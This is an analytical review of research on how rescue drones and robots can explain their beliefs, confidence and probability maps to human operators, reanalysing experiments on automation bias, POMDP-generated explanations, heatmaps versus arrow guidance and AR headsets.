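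How high the probability must be before sending a ground team depends on how much time each mistake would waste. Suppose the team loses one hour if it walks to a false find, and ignoring a real find delays the rescue by three hours. Sending the team then saves time on average whenever the probability is above 0.25. The drone's report of a person in area C has a probability of 0.667. If the drone made a second pass and saw nothing, the probability would fall to 0.308, which is still above 0.25. The team should therefore leave at once, because a second pass couldn't change the decision. This calculation treats the errors on the two passes as independent, which they may not be. For the report with a probability of 0.058, it makes sense to look again first.

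A closer look isn't always possible. In November 2020, the Boulder squad searched for a missing hiker in the mountains after dark. There was a possible sighting near the drone, but the crew could not confirm it from the air. In such cases, the commander also needs to know that waiting for a better picture won't help.

### Counting an area as searched, or recalling the robot

The same search shows why a flight over an area may reveal little about who is there. At one point the drone was about 2,000 feet from the ranger on the mountain. Ray and colleagues report that its 30x-zoom daylight camera could have been effective at that distance, but its thermal camera could not show enough detail in the cliffs.

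Even a correct probability of detection can mislead if it is an average over the ground. Suppose fields cover 90% of an area and ditches cover 10%, and the drone detects a person with probability 0.9 in a field and 0.2 in a ditch. Averaged over the ground, the probability of detection is 0.83. But if a hiker in that area would be in a ditch with probability 0.7, the chance of finding her is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

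A commander who saw "83% searched" would probably move on too early. It would be more useful to know that the drone had checked the fields well and the ditches badly, because a ground team could then walk the ditches.

Sometimes a sensor gives no information about an area. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a paper on software agents that analyse satellite images in crises, lists reasons an image can't be used to answer a question. Smoke or cloud may cover the area, the image may be out of date or too coarse, or the sensor may be the wrong type, like an ordinary camera at night. The paper proposes that the agent decline to answer in these cases. A search drone's display should likewise distinguish "nobody detected" from "unable to see".

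The November search, for a hiker who did not survive, also ended with a decision to recall the drone. The long flight to the mountain used up much of the battery, and a software limit stopped the drone from climbing the last 430 feet to the summit. The crew ended the flights because of the lack of good launch sites, the possible sighting and approaching bad weather.

To decide whether to recall a drone, the operator mainly needs to know what it could achieve in its remaining flight time. The squad's drones already estimated that time from the battery level and the distance to the landing site. Pilots relied on this estimate, and some also used the automatic return function when nothing was wrong. Crews accepted the estimate but avoided the automatic search patterns, perhaps because the estimate is a single number that a pilot can use for one decision or ignore.

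### What did rescuers ask for, and what did researchers infer?

The officers in Zhou and colleagues' focus groups talked mainly about their work. They said they had too few people, witnesses confused the colours of clothing, and missing people often didn't behave like the typical cases in the handbook. They were open to robots that would save them effort, and one officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter".

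The researchers then proposed that whenever a computer suggests a change of plan, it should show what changed, what triggered the change and what remains uncertain. They also want a record of who approved the change, so that commanders can defend their decisions later. This design fits the needs in the table well, but the officers had not tried it. The sessions dealt with hypothetical robots after a short slide presentation, and the researchers took notes instead of recording the discussions.

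Other responders also mostly wanted facts about the scene. In the survey by Ruan and colleagues, they listed the type of emergency, the people involved, hazards, distances and available paths as important. They said the causes of overload included fragmented information and having to decide quickly on incomplete or uncertain information. In an interview with Texas A&M (2021) about the collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, the rescue-robotics researcher Robin Murphy similarly said that crews used drones to look for damage, access points, dangers to responders, victims and fires.

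Nobody in these accounts asked to see a robot's belief or its goal weights. That is weak evidence against showing them, since the questions were about other things and few of the robots acted autonomously. But the case for explaining beliefs comes mainly from researchers rather than operators. Mott and Williams, for example, argue that robots for wilderness searches must help people maintain *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the robot when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. They ask whether a searcher would know which environmental conditions affect the robot's abilities. The thermal camera in Boulder shows why this question matters.

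### Do people notice when an explained decision is wrong?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without question and ignore evidence against it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, looked for it in people watching several search drones at once.

The drones followed rules for switching between activities such as searching and tracking, and did not plan over a belief. The explanations could therefore be simple, covering what the drone had detected, its response, and the reason for it. For example, a drone that detected mist would fly lower and slower to see better. When 26 students tried an early version, 83% could not understand or check everything that happened at the same time. The designers then put a short label next to each drone on the map, showing the event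 and the response. A larger box with details and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold.

For the main study, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recorded videos of five simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. They analysed answers from 78 online participants without drone expertise and seven people with drone experience. The online participants each watched one video, and the experienced group watched all five. The video stopped after a drone gave an explanation, and participants answered questions about what was happening. The online participants also rated their workload.

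| What happened in the video | Mission details that online participants got right | Median workload |
|---|---|---|
| One drone mistook an object for a person and tracked it | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly reported mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone found a person, another falsely reported mist; short labels | 39.5% | 86 |
| The same two events, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| Two drones responded correctly to problems, and one asked for manual control | 49% | 74 |

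When a single drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it had done and why. When a person and false mist were reported together, 64% of the online participants who saw short labels understood both responses, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the added detail made the responses harder to understand. That may be right, but different people watched each video, and with 78 people across five videos, a handful could account for the gap. The short labels didn't reduce the reported workload.

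More worryingly, five of the seven experienced participants accepted the false person as real. In the video with short labels and two events, all seven confirmed the real person in the footage, but only two noticed that the other drone was wrong about the mist. This may partly reflect sensible priorities, as one of the seven thought the weather alert was unimportant and confusing. One online participant was checking that two drones would not collide and never verified the mist report.

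Among the online participants who saw the false person, 81% looked at the video feed or said they wanted to, but difficulty recognising objects in the footage was by far the most common complaint about that mission. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% looked at both video feeds.

Showing details only for uncertain decisions also has a flaw, because operators then get the least explanation when the robot is confident but wrong. In the video with short labels, the false mist report came without a detailed explanation because the drone's confidence was high.

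Agrawal and Cleland-Huang write that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because nobody saw the same errors without explanations. Participants scored low on the mission where the drone wrongly reported a person, but anyone who believed the drone would get those questions wrong, whether the explanation had persuaded them or they would have believed it anyway. The researchers also discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant, and some of these may have come from people confused by the mission.

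Participants correctly reported about four details on average, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend limiting an explanation to four critical pieces of information. That limit is a reasonable starting point for a designer, though it is based on what people could report after a short video they couldn't control. The request for manual control, which came with a blinking icon and specified exactly what decision the operator had to make, did better than most of the other messages. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the mechanical failure and said they would have taken over.

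## Does it help when the robot states its readings or its confidence?

The labels in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study named an event and a response, such as mist and flying lower. A robot that plans over a belief can also report how sure it is and how often its sensors fail. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote a program that turns each part of a POMDP into an English sentence. They tested some of these sentences on people who had to decide whether to follow a robot's advice.

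Their simulated robot scouts buildings in a foreign town ahead of a person who must search them. It has a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen, and a microphone for picking up conversations. The robot declares each building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Although the setting is military, a rescue commander faces a similar decision when judging a drone's report of a possible find.

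### A sentence for each part of the model

The designers write the sentences in advance with blanks in them. During the mission, the program fills in the blanks using the robot's model and its current belief.

| Part of the POMDP | Example | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | The option with the highest expected reward |
| Belief | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | The probability that the building is safe |
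| Outcome probability | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" without protective gear | The belief and the transition model |
| Observation | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | The latest reading |
| Sensor error rate | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | The observation model |
| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | The expected reward for each goal |

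The outcome probability takes a small calculation, which averages the chance of injury over everything the robot considers possible:

$$P(\text{injury}) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,P(\text{injury} \mid s, \text{no gear})$$

If the robot assigns danger a probability of 0.33, and danger always injures an unprotected person, the probability of injury to that person is 0.33. If danger injured an unprotected person only half the time, the probability would be 0.165.

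For the reward, the program calculates separate expected values for the person's health and for the time spent. It then picks a ready-made sentence for each, depending on whether the value is positive or negative, so the explanation leaves out the size of the effect. For example, the sentence about the gear would be the same whether putting it on took ten seconds or ten minutes.

These templates also have no sentence that compares two options. The robot that stops in the corridor to listen could use them to report its belief and the microphone's accuracy, but not to say that listening first saves time on average.

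### An experiment with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 202 of them. Only three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. Each person worked with one of eight versions of the robot and completed three missions of eight buildings each.

Half of the versions were always right. The others had a broken camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, a companion paper by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, reports that about one recommendation in six was wrong. When participants entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right. If they met danger without the gear, their character died and the team had to search the town again from the start. But the gear took 30 seconds to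 put on and 30 to take off, and each mission had a time limit.

The robot gave its recommendation in one of four ways: alone, with the readings of the NBC sensor and the camera, with the readings of all three sensors, or with its confidence as a percentage. These were the results with the faulty robot:

| | No explanation | Two readings | Three readings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
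| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The version that stated three readings and the version that stated its confidence both did significantly better than the other two versions on every measure except the share of recommendations followed. These two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

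Explanations from the perfect robot had no significant effect on any of the measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants working with this robot never needed to question it and may not have read its explanations closely.

The participants had little information besides the robot's messages. *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues) describes how the designers left out the raw sensor readings and a map marking buildings as safe or unsafe, so that people would depend on those messages. A drone crew with a live video feed starts with more information, so an explanation might add less.

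### Why did two readings fail and three succeed?

A reading is informative only if it is more likely in some situations than in others. A camera that can't detect gunmen reports "no gunmen" whether or not they are there. Participants might learn from experience that the camera was broken, but they still wouldn't know whether to wear the gear at the next building. Wearing it every time was safe but slow. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015), the first report on the two-reading version, gives this as the reason that version didn't improve decisions.

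The microphone adds a second source of evidence about gunmen. Suppose they are in a building with probability 0.3, and the microphone picks up suspicious talk 80% of the time if they are there and 10% of the time if they aren't. The broken camera leaves the probability at 0.3. Suspicious talk raises it to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = 0.77$$

Suppose the robot declares the building safe but reports that its camera detected nobody and its microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. A participant who reads those readings can still put on the gear.

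Stated confidence helps for the same reason. When the microphone and the camera disagree, the robot's confidence falls, so it tends to state a lower percentage when it is wrong. A participant can follow a simple rule, such as ignoring the robot when it is less than 75% confident. This depends on a working sensor contradicting the broken one, because otherwise the robot could be confident and wrong.

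No version in this experiment included the sentence about the sensor's error rate, which a commander would need before counting an area as searched.

### Could something else have caused the improvement?

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested the four kinds of message in two stages. They first compared messages that gave two readings with messages that gave no explanation. When the readings didn't help, they recruited more people and gave them either three readings or stated confidence. They also dropped the sentences that advised wearing the gear, to avoid repetition. They may also have added the microphone then, because they describe the NBC sensor and the camera as the robot's only sensors in the two-reading version.

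The rise from 52.2% to 97.0% therefore compares people from different rounds of recruitment, and the rounds may have differed in other ways. (The companion paper doesn't mention two rounds. It attributes the larger number of people without explanations to extra recruitment after a server failure.)

With the perfect robot, the success rate in the first round was 77.4% without an explanation and about 76% with two readings, a figure calculated from the published averages. In the second round, it was 91.7% with three readings and 94.7% with stated confidence. Yet people in the second round did not follow the perfect robot more often, so it is hard to see how the explanations could have produced the extra successes.

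One possible cause is that people who were doing badly dropped out. Wang and colleagues excluded 18 participants with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. Judging by the participant numbers in the different papers, these losses came from the second round, which started with 25 people per version. If everyone missing from that round is counted as failing every mission, the perfect robot's success rates fall to 66% with three readings and 72% with stated confidence, and the advantage over the first round disappears.

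The same adjustment, counting missing people as failures, makes less difference with the faulty robot. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, count 21 people in the three-reading group and 23 in the stated-confidence group. The adjustment lowers these groups' success rates to 79% and 89%, still far above 52.2%. Alternatively, if the second round was easier by about 17 percentage points, that would account for less than half of the improvement with stated confidence. The explanations probably helped, but the published figures may overstate how much.

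The 2015 and 2016 papers also give different success rates for what appear to be the same participants, and the difference is unexplained. In the 2015 report, participants succeeded in 2.6 of three missions (87%) with the perfect robot and 1.7 (57%) with the faulty one. The 2016 figures work out to about 77% and 47%.

### Is it good that people trusted the faulty robot?

When the robots stated their confidence, participants rated the ability of the faulty robot, which was wrong a sixth of the time, almost as highly as that of the perfect robot (6.15 and 6.18 out of 7). The perfect robot averaged 6.46 across all its versions.

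However, an overall rating can't show whether trust is calibrated. The participants' decisions can, at least roughly. A decision was correct if the person followed a correct recommendation or ignored a wrong one. Combining the share of correct decisions with the share of recommendations followed and the robot's error rate gives these estimates for the faulty robot:

| Message | Correct recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations ignored |
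|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 43% |
| Two readings | 81% | 41% |
| Three readings | 91% | 66% |
| Stated confidence | 96% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that one recommendation in six was wrong in every group, although restarts after a death could have changed that share. A later paper on the same data gives the robot's accuracy as 80%. Using that figure would change the estimates by at most four points.

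By this measure, three readings and stated confidence improved calibration. People followed more of the robot's correct recommendations and fewer of its wrong ones. Without an explanation, people ignored so many correct recommendations that they would have made more correct decisions by following the robot every time. Even with stated confidence, they followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

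The high ratings may partly reflect how well people could work with the robot. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust*, Wang and colleagues looked at the 105 people who had the faulty robot. Trust was higher among people who made more correct decisions, and this correlation rose from 0.26 in the first mission to 0.54 in the third. The correlation between trust and simply following the robot was near zero in the first mission and 0.28 in the third. The people with the highest trust had ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the correct one after it.

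People may also rate the robot more generously when they succeed. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed data from 199 participants in the 2016 experiment, controlling for which version of the robot each person had and how often the person followed it. People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even though its behaviour was the same. Each additional correct decision out of 24 was associated with ratings about 0.13 points higher for benevolence and 0.08 points higher for integrity. Correct decisions were not significantly linked to ratings of the robot's ability, but only 78 people had answered all of the ability questions.

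Ratings of understanding have a similar problem. Participants rated their understanding of the perfect robot at 5.98 and of the faulty one at 4.70, although both gave the same kinds of messages. People who received only a confidence figure also reported understanding how the robot made decisions, even though the figure doesn't show that. Wang, Pynadath and Hill call this concerning and acknowledge that they didn't test participants' actual understanding.

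### A second experiment tests understanding directly

The four papers with results from 2015 to 2017 share participants, so they are not independent evidence. The main paper's 202 participants equal the pilot's 121 plus another 81 from the second round, and the companion paper and the paper on trust each use part of this group. In 2018, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues reported new evidence in *Is It My looks?*, from tests of 61 students at a US military school.

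This time, each student worked with every version of the robot, in varying order. This removes the main weakness of the first experiment, because the same people made decisions with and without stated confidence. Each of the eight missions covered 15 buildings, and the robot was wrong about three of them.

The costs were also more exact. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 40 seconds in total, while meeting danger without it cost three minutes. If the gear always protects the wearer, it saves time on average when the probability of danger is above

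$$\frac{40}{180} = 0.22$$

Students should therefore wear the gear when the robot reports "safe" with 67% confidence, but not when it reports 90%. Wearing it in all 15 buildings, at 40 seconds each, would use up the whole ten-minute limit.

| | No explanation | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
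| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

Wang and colleagues point out that with stated confidence, students followed the robot 78.9% of the time, close to the 80% of the time that it was right. This is weak evidence of calibration, because someone who ignored one recommendation in five at random would also follow the robot 80% of the time but make only 68% of decisions correctly. The rise in correct decisions is better evidence, since always following the robot would have scored 80%. Students who got no explanations scored well below that, and their figures imply that the robot was nearly always right when they ignored it.

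The last row of the table matters most to anyone who relies on self-reported understanding. When the robot stated its confidence, students felt they understood it better but were worse at naming the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without a percentage to guide them had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

A rescue crew may need to decide whether to send a team now and also to work around a failing sensor. A percentage can help a commander make that decision, while a pilot who knows that the thermal camera is failing can switch cameras or fly closer. Sensor readings might help the pilot more than a percentage would, but the 2018 experiment didn't include them.

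Some robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect, perhaps because students moved on to a new robot before they could see any improvement. A dog-like body slightly lowered trust during the first mission and made no significant difference afterwards.

### Does it help to report what the robot has learned?

In a later experiment, which Gurney and colleagues summarise in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, the robot learned during the mission through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a robot's choices according to their results, instead of planning with a POMDP. Participants searched 45 buildings with one of three versions of the robot. The first gave only its recommendation, the second added the sensor reading behind it, and the third also reported what it had learned from each result. After a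 mistake, for example, the third might report that it had updated its model and whether it would make the same recommendation again given the same readings.

People who received the most detailed messages followed the robot more often and made more correct decisions than the other two groups. This seemed to be because they were more willing to go in without protective gear when the robot advised it. The robot made the same mistakes in the same order for all three groups, so the messages were the only planned difference.

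This result contrasts with the 2018 experiment, where the promise to learn failed, probably because these messages told people what to expect at later buildings and people could see whether it happened. But this experiment didn't test the reports of learning without the sensor readings, so we can't tell whether the reports would have helped by themselves.

People also differed in how readily they followed the robot. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalyzed the data from all three experiments to see whether a questionnaire about trusting other people could predict this. It did not in the first two experiments, and in the third, with the learning robot, people with higher scores followed the robot less. Their first decision was a better predictor, since those who followed the robot at the first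 building went on to follow it nearly 12 percentage points more often than the others.

### Words, percentages or frequencies?

A robot can express the same belief as "probably safe", "67% safe" or "safe in two cases out of three". None of these experiments compared such wordings, so the evidence on them comes from research on how people understand risk, which Wang, Pynadath and Hill review in their main 2016 paper.

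People's preferences about how to express probabilities are a poor guide to what helps them decide. A 2009 review by Visschers and colleagues found that people prefer to receive probabilities as numbers, because numbers are accurate, but use words when telling someone else. In Waters and colleagues' 2006 study of medical decisions, people did better with percentages than with frequencies such as "2 out of 3", yet said they preferred words to numbers.

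In the 2018 experiment, "probably safe" would have covered both 67% and 90%, although those two figures called for opposite decisions about the gear. Designers could make words work by tying them to the decision, for instance by using "probably safe" only when the gear isn't worth the time. But they would then have to change the cut-off for the phrase whenever the time the gear takes or the harm it prevents changed. A percentage would stay correct, but the operator has to know how to act on it.

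Vivid information can also reduce the influence of a number. In a 1989 study by Hendrickx, Vlek and Oppewal, numerical information about a risk influenced people less when they also received anecdotal evidence. Similarly, if a drone sends a picture that looks like a person lying in the snow, the picture might reduce the influence of the drone's estimate that the probability of it being a person is 6%. The study didn't involve robots or rescue images, so designers would have good reason to test the picture and the number together.

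## Does it help to show operators the probability map?

A stated confidence of 67% covers one building, but an operator has to choose between many places to search. A probability map shows the probabilities for all of them at once and leaves the operator to work out where to go. An arrow on the ground shows where to go without giving the reasons. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2022), in *Descriptive and Prescriptive Visual Guidance to Improve Shared Situational Awareness*, compared maps and arrows in a game in which people looked for hidden mines with help from a simulated drone.

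Participants wore an augmented-reality headset that showed a grid of 45 virtual cardboard boxes, nine by five, on the floor of a real room. Four of the boxes hid a mine. Each turn, a participant could walk one square or open the box where they stood, which defused any mine inside. Leaving a mine unopened set it off, which lowered the participant's score but didn't end the game. The drone could fly three squares per turn and scan each one, but it couldn't defuse mines. Tabrez and colleagues compare this to rescues in which an aircraft finds people and a ground crew or helicopter collects them.

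### How the drone searches and gives advice

Each turn runs as follows:

1. A planner picks the drone's moves from the current probability map.
2. The drone flies over three squares and scans each one.
3. The program updates the map with Bayes' rule.
4. A second planner uses the new map to work out the participant's best moves, up to the next box worth opening.
5. The headset shows those moves as arrows, the map as a heatmap (dark purple for low probabilities, bright yellow for high ones), or both.
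6. The participant walks or opens a box, and the result updates the map again.

The two planners have different goals. If a square contains a mine with probability *p*, the drone's reward for flying there includes

$$\alpha\,(0.5 - |0.5 - p|)$$

where α is a weight that the designers set. This reward is highest at *p* = 0.5, where the drone is most uncertain. A second term rewards the drone for keeping its distance from the participant, so that they cover more ground between them. The participant's planner rewards steps onto squares with a high *p*, and it rewards opening a box that holds a mine. So the drone goes to the squares it is unsure about and directs the participant to the ones it is fairly sure about. Someone who expected the drone to fly to the brightest square on the heatmap would often be wrong.

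### Why did the arrows keep turning around?

The drone's sensor gave a false alarm on 10% of scans of empty squares and missed 1% of mines. Suppose every square starts with the same probability, 4/45 or about 9%. If we treat the squares separately, ignoring the fact that there are exactly four mines, one positive reading raises a square to

$$\frac{0.089 \times 0.99}{0.089 \times 0.99 + 0.911 \times 0.10} = 0.49$$

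That may seem low for a sensor that almost never misses. But one scan of the whole grid would produce about four true reports, from the mines, and about four false ones, from the 41 empty squares. Further readings change the probability a great deal:

| Readings of the square | Probability of a mine | Drone's reward for uncertainty (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 0.089 |
| One negative | 0.1% | 0.001 |
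| One positive | 49.1% | 0.491 |
| Two positive | 90.5% | 0.095 |
| One positive, one negative | 1.1% | 0.011 |
| Two positive, one negative | 9.6% | 0.096 |

Suppose the participant is between two squares that have each had one positive reading, and the arrow points east. The drone has more than five times as much reason to scan those squares again as to scan a new one. If it scans the east square, there is a 46% chance of a negative reading, which would lower that square's probability to 1% and turn the arrow west. If it scans the west square, there is a 54% chance that the square's probability rises to 91%, which may also turn the arrow west.

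Tabrez and colleagues call these reversals "switchbacks" and say they arise when a participant is between two possible mines. The calculation shows why they would be common, since the drone tends to go to the squares whose next reading is most likely to overturn its advice. Each reversal may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it looks like dithering to the participant.

The system also has no advance plan for a reading that changes the arrow's direction. It computes a path from the current map, then computes a new one after every update. By contrast, the drone that flew to a ridge to look for a torch already had a plan for what to do if it saw none.

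### What participants did, and what they preferred

Nineteen people played three rounds each, one per display. The researchers discarded one round because the participant had taken the headset off for a long time.

| | Arrows | Heatmap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to finish | 253 s | 297 s | 237 s |
| Mean time per move | 8.6 s | 10.4 s | 8.7 s |
| Average rank for trust (3 is best) | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.52 |
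| Average rank for confidence (3 is best) | 1.37 | 2.05 | 2.58 |
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | – | 78% |
| The same, leaving out decisions to open a box | 90% | – | 83% |

Only the combined display and the heatmap differed significantly in total time. The published times imply 27 to 30 moves per round with every display, so participants spent most of the extra time with the heatmap thinking. They ranked both the heatmap and the combined display significantly above the arrows for trust and confidence. Eleven of the 19 participants would have chosen the combined display for a fourth round.

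People trusted the arrows least, yet they followed them most of the time. One participant felt forced to because "there was no other way to gather information". Participants ranked the arrows as more stressful than the heatmap, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but the difference was not significant. The comments suggest that the reversals were the reason. Another participant complained that with arrows alone "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind".

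It is unclear whether the map helped people depart from the advice at the right moments. With arrows alone, people who followed the advice more closely finished in fewer moves (a correlation of −0.49). With both displays, the correlation was only −0.11 and not significant. Tabrez and colleagues take this as a sign that leaving the path does less harm when people can see the probabilities. That is plausible, but a rough calculation from the published figures suggests there were too few participants to tell the two correlations apart. People also followed the advice less often with the combined display, but that difference was not significant, even when decisions to open a box were excluded. These figures also don't separate good advice from bad, so they can't show whether trust was calibrated.

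Even with the heatmap, participants missed changes outside their field of view, and they suggested an alert for new likely mines. Some wanted an explanation when a bright square suddenly faded. In the table, a single negative reading lowers a square's probability from 91% to about 10%, but a heatmap shows only the new colour, not the reading that caused it.

Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, propose an alert for such changes. A pin marks the square, the headset alternates between the old and new maps, and a voice describes the change and how confident the system is in it. They also suggest a small penalty for plans that depart from the previous path. This would keep the arrow from reversing when two routes are almost equally good, but a drop in probability from 49% to 1% could still turn it.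 They did not test either proposal with users. The group later studied when a robot should justify its advice.

### How much of the advantage was practice?

The combined display always came last, because participants needed to have seen both of its parts first. The order of the arrows and the heatmap varied, so each came one and a half rounds earlier on average. If participants got faster by about 11 seconds per round, practice alone would explain the combined display's lead over the arrows. Practice would explain its lead over the heatmap only if they got faster by about 41 seconds per round, so it probably doesn't account for all of that lead.

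But this may be due to the arrows. In the rounds where the order varied, people finished 44 seconds sooner with arrows than with the heatmap. The difference in total time wasn't significant, although the difference in time per move was. The statistical test treated the rounds as if different people had played them, which usually makes a real difference harder to detect.

The evidence for showing the map concerns trust, and the problem with the order doesn't affect that comparison with the arrows. There is no good evidence that the map made anyone faster. Nobody played a scored round without guidance, so the experiment can't show whether the map is better than no guidance. Tabrez and colleagues expect heatmaps to work less well when the task is large or time is short, as in most searches.

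### Headsets can hide the surroundings

Drawing the map on the ground saves the operator from looking down at a screen, but it may not leave more attention for the surroundings. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, gave 30 people either a headset or a phone in a mock search with a robot dog. Both displays showed the same information, including the robot's position, planned path and scan progress, but neither showed probabilities. The researchers stopped the task three times, blanked the headset display and asked participants what was happening.

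At the first stop, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 phone users. The headset did not reliably improve people's understanding of what the robot was doing or their predictions of what it would do next. It also didn't help them notice a toy car crossing their path, an obstacle at head height or a person walking in. Eye tracking suggested this was because headset users spent less time looking at the map but used that time to look at the virtual markings rather than the room.

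A heatmap that covers the floor is a very large virtual marking, and it can hide physical hazards. The mine game had no such hazards, so this problem couldn't have shown up there. A responder climbing through rubble might be better off with a map on a tablet that they look at while standing still.

### Maps that the operator can change

In other recent systems, the operator also edits the map. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes an interface that gives each part of a search zone a probability of containing at least one target. The drones' reports change these probabilities, and the operator can change them too when new intelligence arrives. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) compares interfaces that let people tell a robot, before it sets off, where things such as disaster victims might be.

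The most realistic test of an editable map took place outdoors at the University of Colorado Boulder, as Aerospace America reports. Hunter Ray, who also leads the Boulder Emergency Squad's drone team, was the lead researcher. Thirty-four people, about half of them new to drones, had 40 minutes to find six traffic cones with a real drone while avoiding pretend helicopter traffic, dealing with distractions and listening to radio messages for clues. They could steer by joystick, set waypoints, or mark a few places as interesting or uninteresting and let the software fill in a "reward map" for the whole area. According to Ray, people who used the reward map found more cones, had significantly better situation awareness and thought the drone was simpler to operate.

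These results are encouraging, but Ray described them before publishing them and gave no figures. He has also founded a company to sell a tablet based on similar ideas. If participants could choose whether to use the reward map, the more capable ones may have chosen it.

A reward map shows where the operator wants the drone to look, whatever the drone's belief, so it also differs in meaning from a probability map. In the mine game the two coincide, because every mine counts the same, and Luebbers and colleagues describe their heatmap as showing expected reward. In a rescue they can differ, as in the earlier example of water rising in room 2. If a display blends them into one colour, an operator who sees a bright valley can't tell whether the brightness comes from the drone's evidence or from the operator's own instruction.

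### How much detail should the map show?

The choice of colours also affects which differences in probability people can see. Tabrez and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which makes small probabilities easier to tell apart, because they thought those mattered most in the game. On such a scale, the step from 1% to 9% takes up about three and a half times as much of the colour range as the step from 49% to 91%, even though the second step goes from about even odds to a likely find.

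*Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations* (Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw, 2025) uses a familiar map format rather than a more detailed one. Australian search planners already use a "ring model", which draws circles around the last known position based on how far lost people travelled in past cases. Dacey and colleagues found no evidence that search teams use any other spatial model to define search areas. The researchers simulated a lost person's movements thousands of times, taking the terrain into account, and divided the resulting map into the same bands as the rings, coloured from red for the most likely area to blue for the 75–95% band. They consulted search officers when validating the model but did not test whether the map improves decisions.

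An earlier experiment, in Tianzi Wang's *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (2023), compared four displays that showed the same lost-person model in different amounts of detail: rings, search segments shaded by probability, a heatmap, and lines showing the simulated paths behind the probabilities. Each of the 25 students used all four displays to assign four search teams to parts of a wilderness area, for up to five rounds.

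| Median score | Rings | Shaded segments | Heatmap | Simulated paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Time per round, compared with rings | 1 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

The rings scored lowest on self-reported understanding and trust. Students tended to find the missing person in fewer rounds with the simulated paths than with the rings, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also spent significantly longer on each round with the simulated paths than with any other display. The shaded segments led to a lower workload than the rings, perhaps because students had to choose between segments and this display gave each segment a single colour.

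This suggests that familiar rings alone convey a detailed model poorly, at least to students who hadn't used them before. It doesn't count directly against Dacey and colleagues' design, because its bands follow the terrain and so carry far more information than circles. In Wang's second study, the most detailed display scored highest for felt understanding, whereas the heatmap had scored highest in the first. So designers can't simply copy one level of detail from these studies. It seems safer to match the map to the decision, giving one value per segment to a commander who is assigning segments and finer detail to a pilot who is flying within one.

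### What the map leaves out

A map shows only the current belief, so it can hide contradictory readings, as in the earlier example of two rooms at 0.5 each. In the mine game, the heatmap gives almost the same colour to a square that nobody has scanned (8.9%) and one with two positive readings and one negative (9.6%). *SkySearcher* (2026), a planner for a drone that searches from high altitude, keeps a separate coverage map of the ground already observed. A similar map would let the operator tell the two squares apart, although it wouldn't show that the readings disagreed.

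The colours also don't show links between locations, such as those of the two missing children who were almost certainly together. If one mine is left and two squares each have a 50% chance of containing it, opening one shows what is in the other, but the heatmap would look the same if the squares were independent.

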